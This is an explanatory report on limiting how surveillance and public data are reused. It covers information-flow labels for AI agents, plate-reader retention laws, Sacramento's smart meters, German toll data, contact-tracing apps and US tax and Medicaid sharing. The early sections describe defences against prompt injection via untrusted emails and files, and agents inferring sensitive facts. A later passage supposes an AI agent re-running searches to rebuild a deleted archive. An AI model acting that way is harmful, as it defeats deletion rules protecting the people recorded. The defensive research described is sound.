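In three of the settings, the plain agent completed at most half as many tasks with the checks on, because one untrusted email could restrict everything it did afterwards. FIDES recovered some of those tasks. It did worse than the plain agent in travel, where the plain agent's tools mostly ran freely and GPT-4o often handled the placeholders badly. With o1, a model that reasons at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so today's models would probably do even better.

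Even a better model can't complete a task that the rules forbid. In 44% of the banking tasks, the agent has to read data before it can decide what to do, for example when it has to follow instructions in a file. The checks deliberately block many of these tasks because an attacker could put instructions in a file too. The security result also assumed perfect labelling, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the test used.

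These systems mainly protect users from outsiders, and a list of permitted readers doesn't limit what those readers may do with the data. A control-room employee on the list for plate reads could still use them to follow a former partner. The arithmetic would work with purposes in place of names, but the software would also need to know the purpose of each tool call. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assigns each tool of a shop's customer-service agent a purpose (support, sales or marketing) and specifies the categories of data each purpose needs. To look up a customer for support, the agent may use only an email address and an order number. The paper's monitor treats a marketing email without the customer's consent as a violation.

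*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* describes a system that takes the agent's purpose from the user's request. It turns each request into a short-lived certificate that narrows which of its permitted tools the agent can use. The certificate covers the agent's actions at the time, but doesn't prove that later uses of the returned data serve the same purpose.

These tools are new. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of its framework for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. Data could also lose its label if an agent saves it to a file and opens the file later. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a system that prevents this by storing the label with the file, so the label survives a restart.

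Label creep is the spread of restrictions until they block harmless work, and it is a risk in any system that adds labels without removing them. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of five to 20 agents, without using any language models. An agent that received restricted data stayed restricted. Teams did best when every agent could contact every other one directly, because passing restricted data through a third agent restricts that agent too. Adding agents also helped, but a fully connected team of 20 has 190 links to monitor, compared with 10 for a team of five. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement stopped it, so someone still has to decide when to loosen a label.

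### Missing, vague and altered labels

Most existing data have no provenance label. In November 2020 the GFF and its partners filed their complaint against Hamburg's police law. At the hearing, the constitutional court's judges asked how police could respect purpose limitation in later processing when, in the complainants' account, nobody marked where the data came from. GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution* calls the answers insufficient. Any attempt to automate the join rule faces the same problem. If police records don't show whether a phone number came from a suspect, a witness or a wiretap, software cannot compare purposes.

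Designers therefore have to decide what a missing label means. In Microsoft's release of FIDES, a tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. That keeps agents working, but data from that tool can go anywhere, and Microsoft has asked users whether they would prefer a stricter default. For purpose labels, the safest default is to allow no use of unlabelled data. That rule would quickly break most old systems, which is a good reason to begin in a logging mode, as Meta does.

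The join rule fails when labels are vague, even if the software works correctly. Suppose the city with plate reads, dispatch records and billing addresses had labelled all three "public safety". The intersection would also be "public safety", and the query the software previously refused would run. San Diego's 2016 ordinance did list public safety among the uses of its streetlight poles, so a label copied from it would have excluded very little. Before anyone adopts a label, a reviewer should be able to name a realistic query that it forbids.

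People can also change labels. Meta's engineers must be able to relabel data, because label creep would otherwise make the system unusable, and the company requires separate safeguards such as expert review. In AI training, engineers can manually override the label the system infers. In a city, an administrator under pressure after a murder could add "criminal investigation" to the plate reads in a minute, and every later search would then pass the check. The change could be justified, but it should be debated. A label change becomes an open decision, which function creep lacks, if it needs two people from different departments, keeps the old label on file with its date, and goes to the body that approved the original purpose.

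A purpose check can also depend on what the user claims. An employee whose job covers both stolen vehicles and signal timing can state whichever purpose gets the request approved, and only an audit of the stated reasons would reveal a false one.

Labels are weakest when someone can draw a sensitive conclusion without joining datasets. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022) studies protected facts that can be inferred from related data. If a database hides one nurse's hourly pay but every nurse on her grade earns the same, a colleague's pay reveals hers. Plate reads alone could show regular hospital visits that suggest a driver is on dialysis. In Qiao and colleagues' leakage experiments, agents drew sensitive conclusions from material they needed for the task.

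Costa and colleagues don't claim that FIDES prevents this. They guarantee only that restricted data won't flow directly to the wrong place, and someone who watches which tools the agent calls may still learn about the data from its choices. Limiting answers to yes or no reduces what one question can reveal, but each answer can halve the number of candidates. Nineteen well-chosen questions are enough to single out one of the city's 300,000 vehicles, since 2^19 is 524,288.

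### A small version for the invented city

The transport department has four sources and five tools, so it doesn't need a system like Policy Zones. It can put a small program between the agent and the tools and give each source a label copied from the promise in that source's inventory entry.

| Source | Allowed purposes |
|---|---|
| Camera video, and everything the software derives from it | signal timing |
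| Vehicle counts | any |
| Permit register | permit administration |
| Traffic complaints | answering the complaint |

For each conversation, the program keeps a list of allowed purposes. The list starts with every purpose, and each tool result removes those that its source doesn't allow. When an employee asks who owns the vans near the hospital, the camera search reduces the list to "signal timing". The permit lookup would then leave the list empty, so the program blocks the call and records the attempt. Vehicle counts allow any purpose, so adding them to the video removes nothing from the list. The vectors that the search software computes from the video get the same label and 30-day deletion date as the video.

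Police requests need an exception that doesn't widen the label for everyone. After the disclosure officer approves the release of an hour of video of a stabbing, the program can make a copy labelled only with that case number and leave the original unchanged. If an officer later tries to match the copy with footage from a different case, the two labels have no purpose in common, so the combined footage has no permitted use. This protection lasts only while the copy stays in a system that reads the labels, so the inspector who signed the request is still responsible for what happens to it in the police's own files.

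The department runs the program in logging mode for a month before letting it block anything. Engineers can then separate real violations from harmless ones, such as the hourly lane report, and approve a counting rule for that report. The contract manager should also ask whether the video company can apply labels inside its own search product, because the city's program checks only the calls that pass through it.

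However well the program works, an employee can still read a plate number on the screen and type it into a new conversation, where nothing marks it as coming from a camera. The department therefore keeps its earlier change to the permit lookup, which returns only "valid" or "not valid". The label also doesn't stop anyone looking at the plate reads for signal timing from noticing the hospital visits. The city could have prevented that only by never storing the plates.

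## Collecting less and deleting sooner

Approvals, restricted tools and purpose labels work only while someone maintains them. Data that were never stored need no such upkeep, because they can't be disclosed under a court order, stolen or analysed by a later AI model. The GDPR's data minimisation principle allows a controller to collect only the personal data it needs, and its storage limitation principle forbids keeping them in identifiable form for longer than necessary.

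The drawback is that the data is also unavailable to people with a good reason to use it. If San Diego's streetlights had sent only traffic counts, detectives could not have followed the masked killer.

### Ways to hold less

The invented city's cameras could count vehicles themselves and send only the totals. If each camera covered three lanes and reported every five minutes, the network would send 345,600 numbers a day instead of 9,600 hours of video, and none would describe a particular car. Processing on the device protects people only if the device then discards the images. San Diego's streetlights counted on the pole but also kept the video, which the police wanted.

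Engineers may need more than counts, such as how long cars take between two junctions, which requires recognising the same car twice. The cameras can do this without sending plates. Each camera computes a code from the plate and a shared secret key, so the same car gets the same code at both junctions. Every hour the city replaces the key and destroys the old one. Destroying it is essential because there are only about 78 billion combinations of seven letters and digits, so a computer with the key could try them all and recover every plate.

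Blurring suits footage that staff have to watch, for example to check that the counter works. The software must blur plates and faces before it stores anything. A search model may still be able to follow a car by its roof rack.

A camera that now only counts traffic could start recording after a software update. A city that wants a firmer guarantee against this can use a sensor that cannot take pictures, such as an induction loop, a coil of wire under the road that detects the metal in passing vehicles. If a city needs images for a while, it can choose how soon to delete them.

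### What each retention period allows

The invented city's cameras record 4 million sightings a day, so the archive holds 4 million for each day of the retention period. With a retention period of three minutes, or 1/480 of a day, it holds about 8,300 sightings on average and more at rush hour. The table assumes that the same 300,000 vehicles are on the road every day.

| Retention period | Sightings held | Average per vehicle | What a search can find |
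|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes | 8,300 | 0.03 | Whether a car passing now is on a list of wanted vehicles |
| Three days | 12 million | 40 | Cars that passed the scene of a crime reported promptly |
| Seven days | 28 million | 93 | Cars near a burglary that the owners discovered after a few days away; one week of anyone's movements |
| 30 days | 120 million | 400 | Habits that repeat weekly, and cars that often travel together |
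| One year | 1.46 billion | 4,900 | A change of job, home or partner |

The first police use listed in the Policing Project's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2024) is comparing passing cars with a hotlist. This doesn't require an archive, but every other search in the table does.

A seven-day archive contains only one Friday and one Sunday, so a single visit to a mosque or church could be a habit or a friend's wedding. Thirty days would usually show which. Seven days is still long enough to reveal a dialysis patient who goes to hospital three times a week. And 93 sightings are far more than the four that singled out most people in the phone study. Shortening the period limits which patterns a model can find, but it doesn't make the remaining records anonymous.

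### New Hampshire's three minutes

About 18 American states limit how long police and other users can store license plate data, according to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers. New Hampshire has one of the shortest limits, but in 2014 its House refused to allow plate readers, even though supporters promised to keep the data for only three minutes. Vermont Public's *No License Plate Readers In New Hampshire, Lawmakers Rule* (2014) reported that members then voted 214-135 not to revisit the issue that year.

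Two years later the legislature allowed the readers on strict conditions. The New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* bars police from recording or transmitting plate numbers anywhere and requires them to permanently delete the numbers within three minutes. If an alert leads to an arrest or a citation, or finds a car sought in a missing-person or wanted broadcast, police may keep that plate number until the court case ends. The readers must not be able to photograph a car's occupants.

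New Hampshire limits how number plate data is collected as well as how long it is kept. The New Hampshire General Court's *Number Plate Scanning Device* defines a reader as one mounted on a vehicle and operated by an officer. A separate statute bans surveillance of public roads, with exceptions such as investigating a particular offence. A network of unattended cameras on poles would probably be illegal there even if it deleted its data quickly.

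The law was due to expire on 1 January 2027. A bill to make it permanent passed its two committees 15-0 and 5-0, and the governor signed it on 28 May 2026 (New Hampshire General Court, *HB1059*, 2026). The votes suggest that police can work under the rule, but this is weak evidence because police who opposed the bill would have risked losing their readers altogether.

### Wyoming's warrants

In 2026, Wyoming legislators worked on limits that Farmer (2026), in *Wyoming lawmakers could pursue some of the nation’s strictest limits*, ranked among the toughest in the country. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, a February bill would have required agencies to delete license plate data within seven days unless it was connected to an investigation. The House declined to consider the bill two days after receiving it.

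In July a legislative committee considered a draft bill that focused on access. Police could have used location data only with a warrant, and only to investigate a violent felony, find a missing or endangered person or identify someone believed dead. McFarland (2026), in *Groundbreaking Bill Would Give Wyoming Residents Property Rights Over Their Data*, reported that police vocally opposed the draft. Sheridan's police chief pointed out that stalking, domestic violence and fraud are often not classed as violent felonies. Much of the other criticism concerned the draft's coverage of fingerprints and similar data, and legislators agreed to deal with plate readers first. On 2 December Hall (2026), in *Lawmakers aim to protect privacy, limit license plate readers like Flock cameras*, reported that the committee would sponsor a strict bill. The full legislature has not yet voted on it.

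A warrant rule lets detectives search old license plate records for a murderer, which New Hampshire's three-minute deletion limit prevents. But a warrant rule protects drivers only while it stays in force, and a later legislature could open the whole archive by adding a few crimes to the list of those that justify a search. A committee of the Arizona Legislature passed a bill with the same weakness. It would ban searches of archived plate data but would not ban keeping an archive.

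### Flock's seven-day default

Flock announced on 13 August 2026 that it was cutting its default retention period from 30 days to seven. Its chief executive explained that over 90% of searches without a full plate happen within a week (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). In the invented city, the same cut would shrink the archive by 77%.

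The default covers less than the announcement suggests. Existing customers keep their current period, and shops and other private customers keep their own terms, according to Flock Safety. New police customers can choose a longer period, and can go up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves it in advance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The change therefore deleted nothing from cameras already running unless their owners asked for it. EFF objected to leaving the choice with the vendor, writing in *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) that "we should not be letting companies decide how much privacy we deserve."

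Flock also introduced Evidence Mode, which lets detectives keep data longer than usual for active investigations. Langley described it as preserving "specific" data. The ACLU of South Dakota, which recommends a 48-hour limit, quotes a Flock statement that the feature preserves data when a search is tied to a case number. Nearly every police search will soon need a case code, so if Evidence Mode saves everything such a search returns, it could exempt much of the data from the seven-day limit. Carscoops' *Flock’s Big Privacy Overhaul Comes Down To One Word* asks who approves each exception and whether the data are deleted when the case closes. A city should get written answers to both questions before adopting the feature.

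### What police might lose

Most stored license plate data concern drivers nobody was looking for. California's state auditor found in 2020 that Los Angeles police held 320 million plate images, 99.9% of which showed vehicles that were not on a hotlist at the time. The best argument for keeping such images is that police often learn only later which car matters, as when a murderer drives away from the scene in a car that is not yet on any hotlist.

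Washington state legislators weighed this argument. An early draft of their bill limited data retention to 72 hours, with exceptions for cases such as violent crime. Candice Bock of the Association of Washington Cities told News From The States that investigators may need longer to work out where a stolen car has ended up. The bill that reached the governor allowed 21 days, Government Technology reported.

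Bock's example is only partly convincing. Once the owner reports the theft, police can put the plate on a hotlist, and every later sighting will trigger an alert. They need the archive for the time before the report, which could be two weeks if the owner was on holiday.

There is little hard evidence on how many investigations fail because data has been deleted. Flock's 90% figure counts searches, not solved cases, and the remaining 10% may include searches related to some of the most serious crimes, which take longest to investigate. Langley's figure also excludes searches for a full plate, which detectives use to trace a known suspect's past movements. Settling the question would require counting the cases in which police asked for data that the system had already deleted.

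### Apple and Google's exposure notifications

In spring 2020 Apple and Google designed a way to warn people they had been near someone with covid-19 without anyone compiling a list of who had met whom. Some governments instead built central databases of these contacts.

Each phone generated a random key every day and used it to calculate 144 codes, one for every ten minutes. It broadcast the current code over Bluetooth and stored the codes it received from nearby phones for 14 days. Someone who tested positive could agree to upload their recent daily keys to a server. Every other phone regularly downloaded the new keys, recalculated the codes and checked whether it had received any of them. If a contact had been long and close enough, the phone warned its owner.

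The contact-tracing server held only random keys from people who had reported a positive test, so even police with a complete copy could not have repurposed it to find out whom those people had met. But in 2021 the privacy firm AppCensus found that Android had been writing the codes that phones exchanged to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read. Google issued a fix.

Apple and Google also barred health authorities' apps from collecting location data. In April 2021, the British government wanted people in England and Wales who tested positive to upload a list of the venues they had checked into, and the companies blocked the app update under this rule. The limit held because the two companies controlled the app stores, which should trouble anyone who thinks an elected government ought to make such decisions.

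Because of this protection, public health officials couldn't see who had received a warning or telephone them. They also couldn't map chains of infection or identify the places where the virus spread fastest. The protection also made it harder for researchers to tell how well the system worked. Chris Wymant and colleagues (2021) studied the app in England and Wales, which about 16.5 million people used regularly. They estimated that it had prevented 284,000 infections in the last three months of 2020 when they modelled the effect of its warnings, and 594,000 when they compared similar neighbouring areas.

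Some research was still possible because the British app sent in limited statistics without names. Luca Ferretti and colleagues (2023) used measurements from 7 million contacts to show how the risk of infection rose with the length of exposure. The designers had to decide in advance what to measure, and this restriction protected users from function creep because no one could use the data later to answer a different question.

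### What deletion doesn't stop

Short retention periods have little effect on software that analyses data as they arrive, as the Border Patrol's search for unusual routes could. A program could add one to a car's running total each time it passed the hospital, then delete the sighting. After a month, the totals would still show whose cars had passed most often. A deletion rule must therefore cover totals, scores and vectors as well as the records used to produce them.

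Deleting data sooner also does little for people who need to keep their current location secret. The San Jose officer who tracked a woman for the man she feared needed to know where she was that day, and he could have found that even in a 48-hour archive.

Deleting the original data doesn't delete copies of it. FCPS, the police department in Fort Collins, Colorado, holds plate data for 30 days unless an officer exports them as evidence. An AI agent could run the same search every week and save the results, gradually rebuilding the archive that the deletion rule was meant to prevent. FCPS also notes that Flock can use anonymised data to train machine-learning models for the department, and deleting the images doesn't delete a trained model. Limits on public agencies may not cover private cameras. In Wyoming, Senator Barry Crago questioned whether the constitution would let the state stop companies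 from recording traffic and keeping the results.

The invented city's transport department moves the counting into the cameras and keeps video for three days instead of 30. The stored video then contains 12 million sightings that someone could extract, down from 120 million. The disclosure officer can save an hour of video for detectives if they ask within three days, and records every request that comes too late. After a year, the city will know from these records how many investigations the shorter period affected. The change works only if the county and the video company also delete their copies after three days.

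A future council could vote to return to 30 days. The archive would then grow from the date of the vote, but nobody could recover the footage the city had already deleted.

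## Writing the permitted uses into law

A statute is harder to change than a city's retention period, and it binds people who never made the original promise, such as the police. Many legislatures have passed laws limiting the use of particular data, and most of these laws seem strong as written. A practical way to tell which ones protect people is to look for cases in which someone with power wanted the data for another use and was refused or was stopped by a court.

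This criterion gives no credit to a law that discourages requests so well that nobody makes one, and it counts a law as a success even if a court steps in only after years of misuse. So it also matters how much data had already been shared and whether the limit still stands.

### Sacramento's smart meters

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned company, supplies electricity to about 650,000 customers. In 2009 it began installing smart meters, which record a home's hourly electricity use. These readings can reveal when people sleep, shower or go away. In 2010 California's legislature passed section 8381 of the Public Utilities Code, under which a public utility "shall not share, disclose, or otherwise make accessible" a customer's usage data to third parties without consent. The law has a few exceptions, and SMUD relied on one in the state's public records law that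 covers police requests related to an "ongoing investigation".

For about a decade, police asked SMUD several times a year to search its customers' records for homes that used a lot of electricity, because they took high use as a sign of cannabis growing. They asked by zip code, and the Sacramento police asked for every one in the city. EFF, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, says SMUD also analysed hourly readings for certain "consumption patterns" and passed on more than 33,000 tips.

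According to EFF, the threshold for high usage fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. SMUD's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain such figures, and one analyst had used 3,500 kilowatt-hours the month before. The lower threshold extended the search to many more homes without requiring any change to the meters or database.

Alfonso Nguyen uses more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. In his account, published by EFF, sheriff's deputies came to his home twice. The first time, one of them pushed his wheelchair aside to get in and search. The second time, they cited a tip from SMUD, accused him of growing cannabis, which he had never done, and threatened to arrest him when he asked for a warrant.

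The city of Sacramento fined property owners nearly $100 million over two years under its cannabis ordinance. EFF says more than 85% of the fines went to owners of Asian descent, and that one SMUD analyst marked a home as suspicious because it was "4k [kWh], Asian". EFF is on one side of the lawsuit, but it drew these claims from documents and testimony obtained in the case.

EFF and a private law firm sued in September 2022 on behalf of Nguyen, another resident, Khurshid Khoja, and a community group, the Asian American Liberation Network. On 20 November 2025 Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled that the searches broke section 8381. An investigation starts from a crime or a suspect, but the police had asked for data on whole zip codes "without any report or other evidence" that anyone there had committed a crime. The judge found that SMUD and the city had developed "a relationship beyond that of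 utility provider and law enforcement".

SMUD had also drafted the request form, which already included the words "ongoing investigation", so every request met the legal test on paper, whatever the officer knew. The ruling quoted in EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) found that SMUD knew the requests reflected only the city's general interest in enforcing cannabis laws. The judge also didn't accept SMUD's arguments that it owned the data, that customers had consented, and that the First Amendment gave it a right to search the data.

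Several claims failed in Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026). The community group had no standing to sue, so only the two residents won. The judge rejected the claim that the searches violated the California constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. EFF disagrees, because SMUD searched detailed readings at the request of the police and then told them what it found. The claims against the city and its police chief also failed, so the order binds only the utility.

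Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) commands SMUD to stop giving police customer information by zip code "in the absence of an 'ongoing investigation'". SMUD had 60 days to report how it had complied. SMUD had already told a newspaper that it would "happily comply" and was grateful to be relieved of a "labor-intensive request".

The case meets the criterion, since the police wanted the data and a court stopped the utility from handing them over. But section 8381 was in force throughout the decade in which SMUD ignored it. Five lawyers worked about 2,190 hours to end the programme, in a case with nearly 100,000 pages of evidence. SMUD had kept few records of what it sent, so the lawyers had to get many of them from other local agencies. They asked the court for about $2.09 million in fees.

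The writ is also narrower than the programme. A request for every home on 20 named streets, or for homes that an AI model picked out by their usage patterns, is not obviously "zip-code-based". The judge's reasoning would probably cover both, because neither request would start from evidence of a crime, but a resident might have to go back to court to confirm it.

### Germany's truck tolls

Since 2005 Germany has charged heavy lorries for using its motorways. A device in the cab works out the route by satellite, and about 300 gantries photograph passing vehicles to catch drivers who haven't paid. The system therefore records where each lorry has been, which is useful to detectives for the same reasons as a network of plate readers.

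In 2003, before Germany's road toll system was working, a local court in Gummersbach held that police could ask the toll operator for data to find a stolen lorry. The federal parliament responded in 2004 by adding a sentence to the toll act, which reads in translation: "Transmission, use or seizure of these data under other legislation is not permitted."

If a law specifies only what data are for, prosecutors can still argue that their general power to seize evidence applies. The German sentence rules out that argument with the words "under other legislation", and in 2006 a regional court in Magdeburg refused prosecutors toll data because of that sentence.

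Political pressure to change the law began almost at once. In late 2005 a lorry driver ran over and killed a car-park attendant at a motorway rest area, and police could not use the toll records to look for him. The interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, called for opening the data to investigators of serious crimes, but Parliament did not change the law.

The next test came in 2008, when a lorry driver began shooting at other vehicles on German motorways, mostly car transporters. He seriously injured a woman. The federal criminal police couldn't ask the toll operator which lorries had been near each shooting, so they put up their own plate readers on the affected stretches and caught him in June 2013. Their president, Jörg Ziercke, then argued for access to toll data. The interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, raised it in that autumn's coalition talks but dropped it after protests.

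This is the clearest success among the cases here. Senior officials with sympathetic reasons asked repeatedly, and both a court and parliament turned them down. Parliament kept the sentence in the toll act that replaced the first one in 2011, and again when it later extended the toll to more roads and lighter lorries.

The gunman stayed free for about five years, and without the limit, toll data might have led police to him sooner. They eventually found him with readers set up on particular roads for one investigation, under their own legal powers. Those readers also recorded other drivers, but only on those roads and for a few months, while the toll system covers the whole network permanently.

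### Contact tracing

During the covid-19 pandemic, governments collected records of who had been near whom and promised that only health officials would use them. Apple and Google designed their system to hold little data that police would have wanted. Other systems held more and relied on the law to restrict its use.

Australia released its COVIDSafe app in April 2020, and its parliament passed a law to protect the data within three weeks. The law allowed the use of app data for contact tracing and little else, and made most other uses a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Like the German toll law, it overrode any other law that would have allowed such a use. Employers and shops could not require anyone to install the app.

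There is no public record of police asking for COVIDSafe data, so the law was never really tested, probably in part because the app didn't work well. It cost about A$21 million and found only two infected people whom human contact tracers had missed. In November 2020 the official who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies reported that some of them had incidentally collected app data along with other material, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. The government shut the app down in August 2022, and the law lapsed 90 days later, as parliament had planned.

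Western Australia's experience suggests that the COVIDSafe law mattered. The federal law didn't cover the state's own app, SafeWA, which people used to check in at shops and pubs. Police obtained SafeWA records in two investigations, one into the December 2020 murder of a motorcycle gang leader. The premier asked the police to stop, but they replied that the law allowed it. In June 2021 the state parliament passed an urgent law to forbid such access.

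Singapore's government launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020 and told the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing. By early January 2021, nearly 80% of residents had the app or a small device that did the same job. On 4 January a minister told parliament that police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them demand almost any record in an investigation. Police had already done so in a murder case but learned nothing useful. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the system, admitted that he hadn't considered the code when he gave his assurances.

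A month later parliament passed a law that limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. The law banned most uses but legalised the one that had caused the controversy. By this section's criterion the original promise failed, because police wanted the data and got them. The law narrowed their access, though there is no public case of police being refused a request outside the list. When Singapore retired the system in 2023, it deleted the identifiable data except those from the murder case.

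In Germany, people checked in to restaurants and bars with a private app called Luca, which 13 of the 16 states paid for. Federal infection law already forbade using such records for anything except contact tracing, partly because police had gone through paper guest lists in the summer of 2020. Luca encrypted the records so that the company couldn't read them, and unlocking them required both the venue and the local health office.

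After a man died from a fall outside a pub in Mainz in November 2021, police wanted to find witnesses. The health office recorded an infection that hadn't happened, the pub released its data, and detectives contacted 21 guests. The local prosecutors apologised in January 2022 and acknowledged that they had no legal basis for requesting the data.

A clear statutory ban and strong encryption both failed in a single investigation because the one office that could unlock the data agreed to help. Luca's operator could not have handed over the data itself, but it also could not tell a real infection from an invented one. Most of the states let their contracts lapse in 2022, and Luca became a payment service for restaurants.

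### American tax, Medicaid and immigration records

In the cases so far, the body that held the data usually didn't answer to the people who wanted it. In the American federal government, the president directs both the agencies that hold data and the officials who want it.

Tax records have the strongest protection. In 1972 the Nixon White House gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Johnnie Walters, a list of political enemies to investigate. Walters refused, with the Treasury secretary's support. In 1976 Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code, which now provides that tax returns and the information in them "shall be confidential". An exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The head of the investigating agency must ask in writing, supply the person's name and address, and explain why the information is relevant. Only staff working directly on the case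 may use the information.

Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, and for decades the IRS encouraged them to do so by promising to keep their details confidential. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with ICE, which then asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people. In August the IRS matched about 47,000 of them and sent ICE their last known addresses.

Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly in Washington suspended the policy on 21 November 2025. In early February 2026 Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts barred ICE from using the addresses it had received. Later that month Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had violated section 6103 about 42,695 times, in roughly nine in ten of the disclosures, because ICE had not supplied a proper address for those people.

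A federal appeals court in Washington was less protective in a separate lawsuit that February. It declined to block the agreement, accepting that the criminal exception can cover a taxpayer's address. The two decisions are compatible because the appeals court considered whether the IRS may ever disclose an address this way, while the other court considered whether ICE had met the conditions. Together they suggest that ICE could lawfully obtain many of the same addresses if it filled in its requests properly.

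The condition about addresses was still useful because it was specific enough for a judge to check line by line against ICE's spreadsheet. She could not have done this with a looser rule, such as one allowing disclosure for "legitimate law enforcement purposes".

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had weaker protection. The federal government had told applicants that it would not use their details for immigration enforcement, and this had been ICE policy since 2013. In June 2025 the Associated Press reported that health officials had given the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) data on enrollees in California, Illinois, Washington state and the District of Columbia. A month later it reported an agreement that would let ICE search the records of all 79 million people in the programme.

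Twenty states sued, and in August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco barred DHS from using their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement because the agencies had dropped a long-standing policy without properly explaining why. The agencies then published an explanation. On 29 December Chhabria let them resume sharing basic details, such as addresses, birth dates and immigration status, about people in the country unlawfully, starting in early January 2026. He kept the block on medical records and on data about citizens and lawful permanent residents.

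The August order had stopped the sharing because of how the agencies made their decision. An old immigration statute requires federal agencies to give immigration officers information about the identity and location of non-citizens when asked, so once the agencies had corrected the procedure, the judge had no ground to keep blocking the sharing of those basic details. A promise in a policy document can delay a new use but won't prevent it if a statute authorises it. The drafters of the German toll law had foreseen this conflict.

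The third set of records belongs to SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a DHS system that grew out of a 1986 law. Agencies use it to check whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. Some states also used it to check voters, but they had to enter an immigration number, so they could not look up people born in the United States. In 2025 DHS linked SAVE to Social Security records, let officials search by Social Security number and upload whole lists at once, and stopped charging states for searches.

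A system for checking immigrants could now check the citizenship of almost any American. State officials had run more than 33 million voters through it by September 2025. On 31 October, after most of those searches, DHS published the notice that the Privacy Act requires for such a change.

On 17 November Judge Sparkle Sooknanan in Washington declined to block the expanded system while a lawsuit against it continued, although she doubted that the changes were lawful. By January 2026 states had checked nearly 50 million registrations, and DHS had referred about 10,000 (0.02%) for investigation as possible non-citizens.

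Supporters point out that only citizens may vote in federal elections and that states have few other ways to check. A 1996 law also requires the immigration service to answer state enquiries about citizenship "for any purpose authorized by law". However, when a check looks for something rare, many of its flags will be wrong, as with the smugglers in the invented city. Texas ran its 18 million voters through SAVE and flagged 2,724 as potential non-citizens. Officials in Travis County then found that about a quarter of the people flagged there had already shown proof of citizenship. A voter who misses the letter asking for proof could lose their registration because of an out-of-date record.

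### Missouri's order on plate readers

Some Midwestern states have little or no regulation of plate readers, as KSMU's *In Missouri, lawmakers across party lines find a common villain* (2026) noted in September. On 16 September, Governor Mike Kehoe signed an executive order to fill that gap in Missouri until the legislature passes a statute. The Missouri Secretary of State (2026) lists the order as directed to "entities receiving state funding".

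*Governor Kehoe Signs Executive Order Establishing Safeguards on Automated License Plate Readers* (Missouri Governor's Office, 2026) sets out the minimum standards for the readers. Police may use them only for "legitimate criminal justice and lifesaving purposes" and must delete most plate data within 30 days. Vendors may not sell, share or commercialise data generated in Missouri, and nobody may connect the cameras to facial recognition. Anyone who misuses the readers faces disciplinary proceedings and, where appropriate, a criminal referral.

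The state's public safety department followed up with guidance, which *SPD responds to ALPR guidance* (Skalicky, 2026) traces to the governor's order. The guidance recommends monthly audits, individual user accounts and stronger penalties for misuse, according to *Mo. Governor Unveils New Safeguards for Police License Plate Cameras* (Benchaabane, 2026).

The order is too recent to have been tested, but its ban on facial recognition is clear enough to enforce. The phrase "legitimate criminal justice purposes" is not clear enough, because it covers everything from murder to vandalism and depends on someone deciding what is legitimate. Sacramento's police would have used the same phrase to describe their searches for cannabis growers. The published standards don't restrict searches for cars or people by description, which Flock already offers, or limit which other police forces may search a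 Missouri agency's cameras.

The executive order's reach is also limited, because it only encourages local police forces without state funding to comply, and existing contracts may stop some of them from doing so. A governor can withdraw the order without a vote, whereas a statute would last longer. *Missouri lawmakers may try to regulate AI, data centers and Flock cameras* (Jackson and Kraske, 2026) reported in early December that legislators may take up the subject in their 2027 session.

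### What the successful limits share

| Case | Rule | Who wanted another use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento's smart meters | No disclosure, except for an "ongoing investigation" and a few other purposes | Police looking for cannabis growers | Court stopped it in 2025, after about a decade and 33,000 tips |
| German truck tolls | No transfer, use or seizure under any other law | Detectives, prosecutors and two interior ministers | Refused each time since 2004 |
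| COVIDSafe, Australia | Contact tracing only, with prison for most other uses | Nobody, as far as is known | Untested; the law ended with the app |
| TraceTogether, Singapore | A promise, then a law allowing seven kinds of serious crime | Police in a murder case | Police got the data before the law existed |
| Luca, Germany | Contact tracing only | Police in Mainz | Officials broke the rule and found 21 witnesses |
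| US tax records | Confidential, with narrow conditions for criminal cases | ICE | Courts intervened after ICE had about 47,000 addresses |
| US Medicaid records | A policy against use for immigration enforcement | ICE | Blocked in August 2025; basic details allowed again from January 2026 |
| SAVE | Notice of new uses, but broad permission to check citizenship | DHS and state election officials | Judge declined to block it in November 2025 |
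| Missouri's plate readers | "Legitimate criminal justice and lifesaving purposes" | Nobody yet | Untested |

Only the toll law kept the data from everyone who asked for it. Sacramento's statute and the tax code worked only partly, and late. There are too few cases to be sure which features made the difference, but the three laws share some that the failures mostly lack.

All three were in place before the demand that tested them. In Singapore and Western Australia, parliaments acted only after police had used the data, and Singapore's had to decide whether to forbid something police had just done in a murder case. Legislators find it easier to refuse a use in general than to refuse it in a case with a known victim.

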